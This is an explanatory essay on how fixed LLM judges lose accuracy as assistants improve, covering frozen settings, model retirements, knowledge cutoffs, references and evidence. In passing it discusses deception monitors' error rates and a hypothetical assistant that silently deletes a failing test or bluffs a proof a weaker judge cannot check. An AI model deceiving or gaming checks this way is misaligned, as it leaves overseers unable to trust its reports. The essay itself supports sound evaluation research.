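# When a fixed AI judge falls behind the models it evaluates

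## What a fixed judge is for and how it goes out of date

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or classifies the output of another model. Its prompt, scoring rubric and settings are part of the judge, since changing any of them can change the verdict. Developers turned to judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because a simple marking program has nothing to match open-ended answers against. A fixed judge is one that evaluators keep unchanged between evaluations, so that scores from different years come from the same judge.

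Suppose a laboratory releases a new version of its assistant every few months and wants to know whether the assistant is becoming more or less dishonest. It asks each version the same 1,000 questions, and the same judge marks every answer as honest or dishonest. The judge marks 125 of the first version's answers as dishonest and 95 of the fourth's. The drop may reflect a value change, meaning a change in what a model tends to favour or refuse when it has the ability and the information to do either. But the judge may also have become less accurate, because the fourth version knows of events later than anything in the judge's training data, handles harder problems, and may word its evasions in ways the judge has seldom seen. Judge obsolescence is this loss of accuracy in an unchanged judge when the outputs, or the world it must assess them against, have changed.

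OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A monitor that reads the models' written reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1% from a near-final gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had taken steps to reduce deception in the newer model, so a real fall is plausible. How much of the gap is real depends on how often the monitor errs on each model, and the card gives a single estimate of its accuracy for both.

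### Judging formats

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helped to establish the practice of using AI models as judges. MT-Bench is their set of 80 multi-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena is a website where the public votes between two anonymous models. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as human raters agreed with each other.

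In pointwise scoring, which Zheng and colleagues call single answer grading, the judge reads one answer and gives it a mark. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either kind of judge can also receive a reference solution to mark against. On ten maths questions, with the two answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. Classification, the format in the dishonesty example, works like pointwise scoring except that the judge assigns a category instead of a mark.

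Pairwise comparison becomes unwieldy for a long series. Comparing every pair among twenty versions of an assistant takes 190 comparisons, while a pointwise judge needs only twenty runs and produces scores that an evaluator can plot over time. However, Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. They raised this as a consideration in choosing a format, and it was more a prediction than a finding. Pairwise verdicts can also change with the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) showed that changing the evaluator can change the result even when the responses stay the same.

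### What has to stay frozen

Fixing a judge starts with its weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) pinned each judge to a revision hash, which identifies the exact model files, and also fixed the prompts, decoding settings and random seeds. Fixing the weights alone is not enough, because the wording of the prompt can also affect the scores. When they reworded the prompt for Mistral-Small 3.2 without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of the judge's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53. The same rewording made no difference to the previous release.

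Judges are just as sensitive to the wording of the rubric. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ranked a panel of language models by how severely they graded school essays, then repeated the test with a paraphrased rubric. The ranking hardly changed in Portuguese, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means an identical order), but in English the correlation was only 0.56. An evaluator therefore has to keep the exact text of the prompt and rubric, preferably in their own storage, because OpenAI plans to close its stored prompts and Evals dashboard on November 30, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page.

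Decoding settings control how the judge generates its reply. They include the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, and any cap on the reply's length. Evaluators can't control some of these settings on a hosted model. Sunkavalli's platform, for example, offered no way to fix the random seed. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists temperature and two related settings as removed in the API version of October 21, 2026, where requests that include them return an error. Anyone with a judge frozen at temperature 0 must stay on an older API version or give up that setting.

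Tools and retrieved material belong on the list too. The web changes from year to year, so freezing a judge with web search means storing the pages it retrieved or removing the search. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, irrelevant facts affected the Qwen judges' scores at least as much as relevant facts in the same format did. The last item is the code that turns the judge's text into a number. Sunkavalli's judges sometimes gave a score of 100 on a scale with steps of 40, and a rule set in advance converted it to 80. A different rule would have produced different scores from the same replies. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a documentation checklist for judges, covers much of this, with entries for the models, prompts and configurations that the evaluators tried and for any change to the criteria after tuning.

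With all of this in place, and the same tasks for each version, freezing the judge ensures that a difference between two scores cannot come from a change in the judge. The difference can still come from the assistant, from chance in either model's sampling, or from the judge's mistakes affecting the two sets of answers differently. Calling the judge repeatedly reduces the part due to chance in its sampling, but Sunkavalli found that averaging the results made a score steadier without making it more accurate.

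### Sensitivity and specificity

To describe a judge's mistakes, evaluators need reference labels, which are verdicts they treat as correct. These can come from an expert, an objective test or some other trusted procedure. Suppose experts label all 1,000 answers from the first version of the assistant, and the counts (invented for illustration) are as follows:

| Reference label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
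|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dishonest answers that the judge flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of honest answers that it passes, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes sensitivity as Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) and specificity as Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0), where Y is the reference label, Ŷ is the judge's verdict, and 1 means the property is present, here dishonesty.

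The judge in the table reports 12.5% dishonesty, while the experts find 10%. The error can be much larger. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that marks 30% of wrong answers as right and 10% of right answers as wrong. This judge would give a score of 30% to a model that got everything wrong.

OpenAI reported that its deception monitor had a recall of 84% and a precision of 81% on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. Recall is another word for sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that were flagged correctly, and it depends heavily on the mix of cases. In the table it is 80 out of 125, or 64%. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were given 500 dishonest and 500 honest answers, it would flag 400 of the dishonest ones and 25 of the honest ones, for a precision of 94%. So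 a precision measured on one set of conversations does not carry over to live traffic, where deception may be far rarer.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity also depend on the outputs it evaluates, so a constant bias can produce different error rates as the outputs change. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2. A judge with that weakness will overrate a new assistant that is wordier than the last. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but they thought they had too little data to establish that the models favour their own answers.

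Judges with extra training for the job have the same difficulty. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), most judges tuned on current models' responses struggled to stay accurate on later models' responses. All of these experiments concern the quality or correctness of answers. It is reasonable to infer that a judge of dishonesty would behave the same way, since it also has to rely on an answer's wording and its own knowledge of the subject.

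This is why checking a judge once cannot establish its accuracy for a whole series of models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats sharing one set of error rates among several models as a separate source of bias. In the dishonesty example, suppose the fourth version is exactly as dishonest as the first but subtler, so the judge catches 50 of the 100 dishonest answers instead of 80. The number of flags then falls from 125 to 95.

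### Obsolescence, judge change and a changed standard

A judge change, which is an announced or silent change to the judge itself, can alter scores for unchanged outputs and produce the same dip on the chart. Researchers use "judge drift" both for this and for a fixed judge going out of date. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes, and they note that the judge model need not change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses it for a judge behind an API that scores differently after a silent version update or a new scoring prompt.

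A reader who confuses the two meanings will choose the wrong test. Li points out that when an evaluator re-scores a stored set of old answers, only a change in the judge can change the result. Re-scoring can therefore reveal that a judge has changed, but it can't reveal that a judge is obsolete, because an obsolete judge still scores the old answers as it did before.

The intended standard can also change. Suppose the laboratory decides, two years in, that flattering a user about a weak essay counts as dishonesty. Some of the reference labels change, so verdicts that were right under the old rubric are now wrong, even though the answers and the judge are the same. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that developers kept revising their criteria as they read more outputs, which it calls "criteria drift".

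Accounts of ageing judges often group changes in the standard with other causes of drift. Kleinkop and colleagues count changes in an application's policies among the causes of judge drift. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) lists a shifting catalogue of items alongside a shifting idea of what "high-quality" means. Grouping them does little harm to a company that only needs its judge to agree with its staff this week. It does real damage in a series that tracks values over time, because scores from before and after the standard is revised measure different things, and improving the judge cannot make them comparable.

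When a judge becomes outdated, the evaluator has to weigh comparability against accuracy. Keeping the same judge preserves comparability only in the sense that every version goes through the same procedure, and the judge can make the same errors for years. A newer judge may be more accurate, but it is not always. Yang and colleagues tested increasingly large Qwen3 judges, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and found a dependable gain only at the smallest step. Zhang and Yang saw one replacement judge give 93% of a pool of research proposals the same score.

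### Hosted models and stored weights

Often the provider decides whether a judge stays fixed. An evaluator who uses a judge through an API identifies it only by name, and some names are aliases that the provider can switch to a different model. Sunkavalli found several such aliases on Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from many companies. A dated name such as gpt-4-0613 is more stable because it refers to one snapshot, but the customer still cannot inspect the weights or the software that serves them, or control how long they stay available. An evaluator who stores the weights can check the files against their hash and run them for as long as suitable hardware exists.

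Sunkavalli lost a judge partway through the study. Claude Sonnet 4 had graded all the Portuguese essays when its provider closed access to it as a "legacy" model, and the endpoint refused all 12 essays used as a routine check. The study has no usable English scores from that judge. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 from its own platforms on June 15, 2026, but Bedrock keeps a separate schedule, so the same model can become unavailable on different dates on different platforms. It retired Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, two months after the notice and fourteen months after the date in the model's name. An annual evaluation that used Sonnet 4.5 from the start would have completed two rounds before the model was retired.

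OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give only two weeks for previews. Zheng and colleagues identify their MT-Bench judge only as GPT-4. OpenAI shut down one GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-0314, on March 26, 2026, and plans to shut down gpt-4-0613, the snapshot behind the undated name, on October 23, 2026. A laboratory with MT-Bench scores from 2023 therefore cannot count on the standard API to extend the series with the original judge, although OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. OpenAI also retires the models being evaluated. It plans to remove both o3 and GPT-5 from the API on December 11, 2026, after which outsiders without dedicated capacity can judge only the answers they have saved from those models.

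Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to bring past models back. Until a provider makes a retired judge available again, only that provider can run it. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used an internal version of o1-preview, from before its safety measures, to grade a set of long-form questions on biological risk. OpenAI had withdrawn the public o1-preview on July 28, 2025, ten days before the date in GPT-5's snapshot name, so no outside group could have repeated that grading when the card came out.

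## When the judge's knowledge of the world is out of date

A language model learns about the world from text that its developers collected up to some date, called its knowledge cutoff. A fixed judge keeps the same cutoff, while new versions of the assistant usually have later ones. Eventually the assistant will correctly report a change in a law or a medical guideline, and the judge, which learned the old version, will mark the statement as false.

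*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) collects cases whose outcomes depend on such changes in German statutes. In one, a tenant receives notice from the landlord on February 10, 2025 and objects by email ten days later. Before 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code required tenants to object in writing, with a handwritten signature, so the email would not have counted. Since January 1, 2025, the section has required only "text form", which includes email.

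Suppose the laboratory's judge has a cutoff of November 2024. The first version of the assistant, with a similar cutoff, answers that the email is invalid, and the judge marks this as correct. The fourth version correctly answers that the email is valid and cites the amendment, but the judge marks this as wrong because it has learned only the old rule.

The fourth version loses a mark under a rubric for correctness, but under a rubric for honesty the same mistake can lead the judge to accuse the assistant of dishonesty. For example, a rubric might tell the judge to flag any answer that presents an invented law, source or event as real. If the answer cites an amendment that appears nowhere in the judge's training data, the judge is likely to conclude that the assistant made it up. A section number and date would help a lawyer check the claim, but to the judge they can make it look like a more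 elaborate fabrication. That judges would make this accusation is an inference, because the experiments on outdated knowledge measure only verdicts about facts.

A more detailed honesty rubric could have one category for claims that conflict with the judge's knowledge and another for inventions. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes a similar distinction in the five labels it gives each legal answer. An answer that applies the overruled *Casey* test for abortion restrictions as current law in 2026 gets a partial pass on one label, while an answer that invents a dissent by Justice Ginsburg fails outright. With separate categories, the evaluator could send the claims that conflict with the judge's knowledge to someone who can look up the current law.

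Models can also be too quick to reject true information. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) reports that a model checking news videos was too sceptical of unusual but genuine events. It once treated February 29, 2024 as a date that did not exist, although 2024 was a leap year, and the error contributed to its calling a genuine video fake. The error may have been unrelated to a knowledge cutoff, but a judge that treats unfamiliar things as false will make the same kind of mistake about recent events.

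Mistakes like these lower the judge's specificity, which was 95% in the invented example of 1,000 answers. Suppose 100 of the fourth version's 900 honest answers depend on events after the judge's cutoff, and the judge flags 50 of them as dishonest. It also flags 40 of the other 800, its usual 5%. Its specificity falls to 90%, and the laboratory's chart shows more dishonesty even though the assistant has only become better informed.

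### Finding the cutoff

An evaluator needs to know the judge's cutoff to tell which answers are at risk, but the provider's stated date is not always reliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find the dates at which their scores suddenly dropped. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the drop came in September 2023, while OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024. Asking the model is no better, since GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021. Grok-4's measured cutoff of late 2024 matched the date from its developer, xAI, but the model gave a date a year earlier.

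A model's knowledge can also become patchy long before it ends. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. An evaluator who trusted it as a judge up to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 would be relying on patchy knowledge for nearly two years of events.

Some models admit that they don't know. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" when it had no answer, and GPT-4o did so, or otherwise declined, on 99% of questions about events after its measured cutoff of October 2023. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the time on events after its own measured cutoff. A judge with a yes-or-no rubric doesn't have the option to decline. Longer answers may also fail to show that a model's information is old. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly about factory workers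 with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, it relied on outdated US standards. It did not mention that this level had become the EU limit in February 2024, or that its information might be old.

### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared how well seven models labelled claims from before 2024 and claims from 2025 as true, false or "Unknown". GPT-4o scored 70.07% on the earlier claims and 48.74% on the later ones. (The paper's text reports these figures as accuracy, but its table reports them as F1, which combines precision and recall.) The correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the truth fell from 0.405 to −0.022, which is no better than guessing. Its share of "Unknown" answers rose from 7.5% to 29%, so part of the decline may be due to caution.

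The later claims may have been harder. RealFactBench mixes general knowledge, rumours and reported events, and Yang, Dai and colleagues do not describe balancing that mix between the two periods. Some of the general-knowledge claims come from older public datasets, and GPT-4o did better on general knowledge (58%) than on events (49%). If the later subset contains more events, some of the drop would have appeared even in a model trained on the later news. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 9 points while GPT-4o lost 21, so the later claims were not impossible to judge, but its advantage could come from fresher training data or from better reasoning about unfamiliar claims. The result shows that a leading model of 2024 could do no better than chance on the events of 2025, but it doesn't show how much of the drop the training cutoff caused.

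Prior and colleagues have newer figures, and their test isolates the effect of outdated knowledge better because every question depends on a specific amendment. They asked ChatGPT-5.1, which is no longer OpenAI's latest model, 115 questions about amendments that took effect after November 1, 2024. It reached the right legal outcome on 40% of them, but its reasoning was never fully correct. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have got about half of those right. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times and got 24% right. These are worst-case figures because the old law gives the wrong answer to every question. In an ordinary set of prompts, far fewer answers would depend on something that had changed.

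The effect also depends on the task. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared scores on questions about research published before and after each model's cutoff. Without web search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.77 before the cutoff to 0.72 after it on multiple-choice questions, but rose from 0.49 to 0.57 on yes-or-no questions. Both these tests and the German one had models answer questions, not judge other models' answers. A judge without outside information relies on the same stored knowledge, so it would probably have similar trouble, though the size of the loss may differ.

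### Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer gives the judge the fact it would otherwise need to have learned. In the tenant's case, the evaluator would write that the email is valid because text form has been enough since January 2025, and tell the judge to mark against that. This often works well. Prior and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash Preview mark answers against their references. On the questions about recent amendments, its scores agreed closely with a legal expert's (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement). The judge in LLMLagBench reached 0.81 and 0.83 with two human annotators, although the benchmark's questions extend past July 2024, that judge's measured cutoff.

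However, a judge can rely on what it learned in training over the reference answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges for this with questions from four existing datasets. For each question, they kept the original reference and made a false one by swapping in a different name or term, then generated one answer to match each reference. The judge only had to mark whether an answer matched the reference it was shown, so it should have accepted the two matching pairs and rejected the two mismatched ones, whatever it had learned in training.

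GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference was replaced with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The losses were especially severe when the answer and the reference were both swapped, so that the judge rejected an answer that matched its reference. An up-to-date assistant faces the same problem when its answer matches the reference but contradicts what the judge learned. The loss almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the false reference. This suggests that the judges could follow the instructions as long as the reference agreed with what they had learned.

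Random swaps probably exaggerate the danger, because they can replace the best goalkeeper with someone who never played football, while a real update is true and usually plausible. With plausible false references, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points, depending on the dataset. The judges also followed the reference more readily on fast-changing facts than on settled ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to give them updated information. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points with either kind of swap, but a laboratory that fixed GPT-4o as its judge in 2024 keeps GPT-4o's behavior for the whole evaluation series.

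Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. With random swaps, stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Step-by-step reasoning helped a little with plausible swaps. An evaluator who adds references would therefore benefit from including some that contradict the judge's training and counting how often the judge accepts answers that match them.

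References are easy to store and reuse, which helps keep scores comparable, but each one needs a date. If the question is only whether a tenant can object by email, the correct answer in 2024 was no, so marking the first version's 2024 answer against the 2025 reference would count a correct answer as an error. Adding references halfway through a series changes the conditions the judge works under, so the laboratory would have to rescore the earlier answers with references of the right date. A reference also covers only what its writer anticipated, so an open-ended answer may make ten claims, only one of which has a reference.

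### Giving the judge dated evidence

An evidence packet is a stored set of documents showing what was known on a particular date. It covers more than a reference answer does, because the text of section 574b can settle many questions the evaluator never thought of. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains such packets for 737 news events from November 2025. Each event has three sets of evidence, with material published up to three days before it, on the day, and three days after. Human reviewers decided whether each set was enough to settle each of 4,392 claims. The right label was "ambiguous" for 3,698 of the claims with the earliest evidence, but for only 1,489 with the latest. Whether a judge should withhold a verdict on a claim can therefore depend on which packet it is given.

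A good packet can make a model much more accurate. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to reproduce the six-level ratings of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on F1 without help, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 with summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But each summary included PolitiFact's rating, so it was closer to a reference answer than to evidence. The German test is a better guide because its packets contained statutes instead of verdicts. When a program selected only the provisions in force on the relevant date, ChatGPT-5.1's share of correct outcomes rose from 40% to 83%.

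A packet with something missing is a harder problem. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They used 48 such replacements among RFCs, the numbered documents that set out internet standards. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. In some conditions it also saw a line from a record of which documents were still in force. When the record was correct, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, as a simple lookup in the record would.

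Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 of the outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Both documents, no record | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
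| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and the judges did not comment on most of the citations they missed. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore detection. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete mostly restored it, except for Gemma, but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer RFC had updated but not replaced, up from none before the warning. Shah and colleagues also gave the judges a way to report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases and Claude in none.

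These judges trusted a faulty record too much, while those in Lee and colleagues' experiments trusted a supplied reference too little. The results are compatible because the models and the conflicts were different. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the reference contradicted facts the judge had learned in training. In Shah and colleagues' study, the record conflicted with something the judge had to infer from two abstracts, and the judge was not warned that the record might be wrong. Shah and colleagues tested only four judges on one collection, and they don't claim to know why the judges behaved as they did.

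The practical danger for a fixed judge is that its packet goes out of date too. A list of current laws from 2025 will include some that have been repealed by 2027, and the judge may accept it without question. The evaluator has to add new material for new answers and keep the old packet for old ones. The judge must also take the dates into account. In a pilot, Shah and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations but also flagged 43 of 48 answers that had been correct on the date in question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to 5.

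### Letting the judge search

Live search needs the least preparation and can find changes that nobody thought to put in a packet, but the gains are uneven. On the German questions, search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 24% to 63% but ChatGPT-5.1 only from 40% to 47%. DeVerna and colleagues found moderate gains even though PolitiFact's own articles were on the web. The sources that the models cited also leaned strongly liberal, which would be a concern for a judge of political answers. RealFactBench reports a larger improvement for GPT-4o, from 64.5% to 83.8%, but Yang, Dai and colleagues reran only the claims it had first got wrong, so the result leaves out any correct answers that search would have changed to wrong ones.

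A judge with a search tool may not use it. In the German tests, the OpenAI and Anthropic models decided whether each question needed a search, and a judge with high confidence in an old rule may be less likely to search for a new one. A judge that does search may find the law from the wrong period. On questions governed by older versions of the law, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for cases set before late October 2014 than for more recent ones. This can be a problem in a long series of evaluations, because re-scoring a 2024 answer in 2027 requires the law as it stood in 2024.

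With search, the input of an otherwise frozen judge also changes as the web changes. The pages available to a model can affect its score. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* reports that DeepSeek R1 scored 0.57 without search, 0.64 with date-limited search and 0.76 with live search on multiple-choice questions about research published after the model's cutoff. If a judge with search scores two versions of the assistant a year apart, part of the difference between their scores may come from changes in the web.

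The retrieved pages, saved with their dates, form an evidence packet. Anyone can use it to rerun the same judge on the same answers or to try a different judge, although two versions of a judge can still disagree when given identical facts. The packet will also have gaps, and someone who knows the subject has to look for them before the judge treats it as complete.

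## When answers are beyond or unfamiliar to the judge

A judge with up-to-date facts still can't assess every answer. Suppose the fourth version of the assistant claims to have proved a difficult result in statistics. A judge that can't follow the mathematics can't tell an honest proof from a bluff. Even a judge that can follow it might misread the answer because no earlier model set out a proof that way. And if the assistant spent three hours writing software and deleted a failing test without saying so, the evidence of dishonesty may be one line in a very long log, which the judge can read without seeing why it matters.

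These problems need different remedies. A judge that lacks the mathematical ability to assess an answer needs to be more capable or have outside help. Training on newer answers might fix the problem with unfamiliar layouts, while long logs require a better way of reading them.

### Solving and judging

*JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether judges can recognise the correct answer to a hard question. It has 350 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same strong model, because a weaker model's mistakes might be too easy to spot, and answers from two different models would differ in style, which a judge could use as a shortcut. A judge that guesses will get about half of the pairs right.

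The 2025 review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* reports that in early results even GPT-4o often did only marginally better than guessing, particularly when it had to find an error in the middle of a chain of reasoning. The best judges no longer do this poorly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on the benchmark in March and April 2026. The table shows seven of them.

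| Judge | Released | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 69.6% |

The first row of the table applies to a laboratory that keeps GPT-4o as its fixed judge. The table doesn't show how GPT-4o would do on answers written in 2026, because Norman and colleagues tested newer judges on old answers, not an old judge on new ones. The pairs have also been public since 2024, so some of the newer judges may have been trained on the questions.

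Newer models are also better at solving problems, but being able to solve a problem may not be enough to judge answers to it. Earlier researchers disagreed about how closely the two abilities are linked, according to *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The JudgeBench team had reported a strong correlation between solving and judging, while another group had argued that the two need not go together. Both had compared whole datasets, so Lin and colleagues also looked at individual questions. Each of their 11 judges first answered the questions itself and then marked answers from three other models as correct or incorrect.

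All 11 judges did better on questions they could solve, but the gap may overstate how much solving matters, because the judges also tended to mark answers as correct. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it could solve and 33% on those it could not. Mistral Large 2 marked answers as correct 22 percentage points too often on the same set. A judge with this bias will do well wherever most of the answers are right, which is likely on easy questions, whether or not it can solve them.

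Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation to remove this effect. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge solves it, J be 1 if the judge gives the right verdict on the other model's answer, and A be 1 if that answer is correct. With r for an ordinary correlation, the formula is:

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

After allowing for whether the answer was correct, the remaining link between solving and judging was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 tabulated combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5.

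More capable models make better judges on average, but for any one judge, failing to solve a question only weakly predicts that it will misjudge another model's answer. An evaluator therefore can't make a fixed judge reliable just by dropping the questions the judge gets wrong. The link may be stronger once the assistant has overtaken the judge, but Lin and colleagues didn't test that case because they deliberately chose judges stronger than the models being graded.

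The lean towards "correct" could matter a great deal in a long series. An outdated judge flags true statements about recent events, which lowers its specificity. A judge facing problems too hard for it may accept a bluffed proof, which lowers its sensitivity. The assistant would then appear to become more honest as it took on harder problems. This is an inference from verdicts on correctness, since Lin and colleagues did not test judgements of honesty.

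One way to tie judging to solving is to give the judge its own answer as a reference. When Lin and colleagues did this, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, and on MMLU-Pro the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging once a judge could solve more than half the questions. But the method is risky with an ageing judge, which will mark the assistant down for disagreeing whenever the assistant is right and the judge is wrong. Somebody has to establish the correct verdict independently. People did this for the data behind *No Free Labels*, a paper on the limits of judges without human grounding, by labelling models' answers to questions such as how three methods of accounting for a stake in another company differ.

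Judges also do better if they reason before giving a verdict. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) had judges choose the better of two responses to coding tasks, showing each pair in both orders. Claude 3.5 and other models that don't produce extended reasoning scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. "Thinking" models did better, which the paper attributes largely to their checking their own work.

### Judges trained on older answers

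*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* tests how well judges trained on answers from one generation of models evaluate answers from stronger models. It uses questions with known answers from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and from MMLU-Pro.

The experiment simulates the passage of time with two groups of answer generators. The weak group represents older models and contains Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, which solve 17–26% of the DeepScaleR problems on a single attempt. The strong group contains Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-24B, which solve 42–50%. Each generator answered every question 20 times, and the researchers paired one of its right answers with one of its wrong ones, much as in JudgeBench.

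They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B (Mistral-24B) as judges. No judge saw its own answers. GPT-4o wrote the training material, which was several judgements of each pair, some reaching the right verdict and some the wrong one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learned to imitate the right judgements. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned to prefer the right judgements to the wrong ones. The third recipe combined SFT and DPO. In the tests, each pair was shown in both orders, and a judge scored a point only if it picked the right answer both times, so independent guesses would earn 25%.

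Let Acc(weak → strong) be the accuracy of a judge trained on weak models' answers when it judges strong models' answers, and likewise for the other combinations. The study's main measures are then:

- FutureProof = Acc(weak → strong) − Acc(weak → weak)
- RefreshAdvantage = Acc(strong → strong) − Acc(weak → strong)
- BackCompatibility = Acc(strong → weak) − Acc(weak → weak)

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it moves from old answers to new ones. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on new answers by training the judge on new answers instead of old ones. BackCompatibility is the difference in accuracy between the retrained judge and the old one on old answers. The next table gives all three in percentage points, calculated from the study's accuracies, for DeepScaleR questions that the judges had not seen in training.

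| Judge | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.2 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
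| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT and DPO | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

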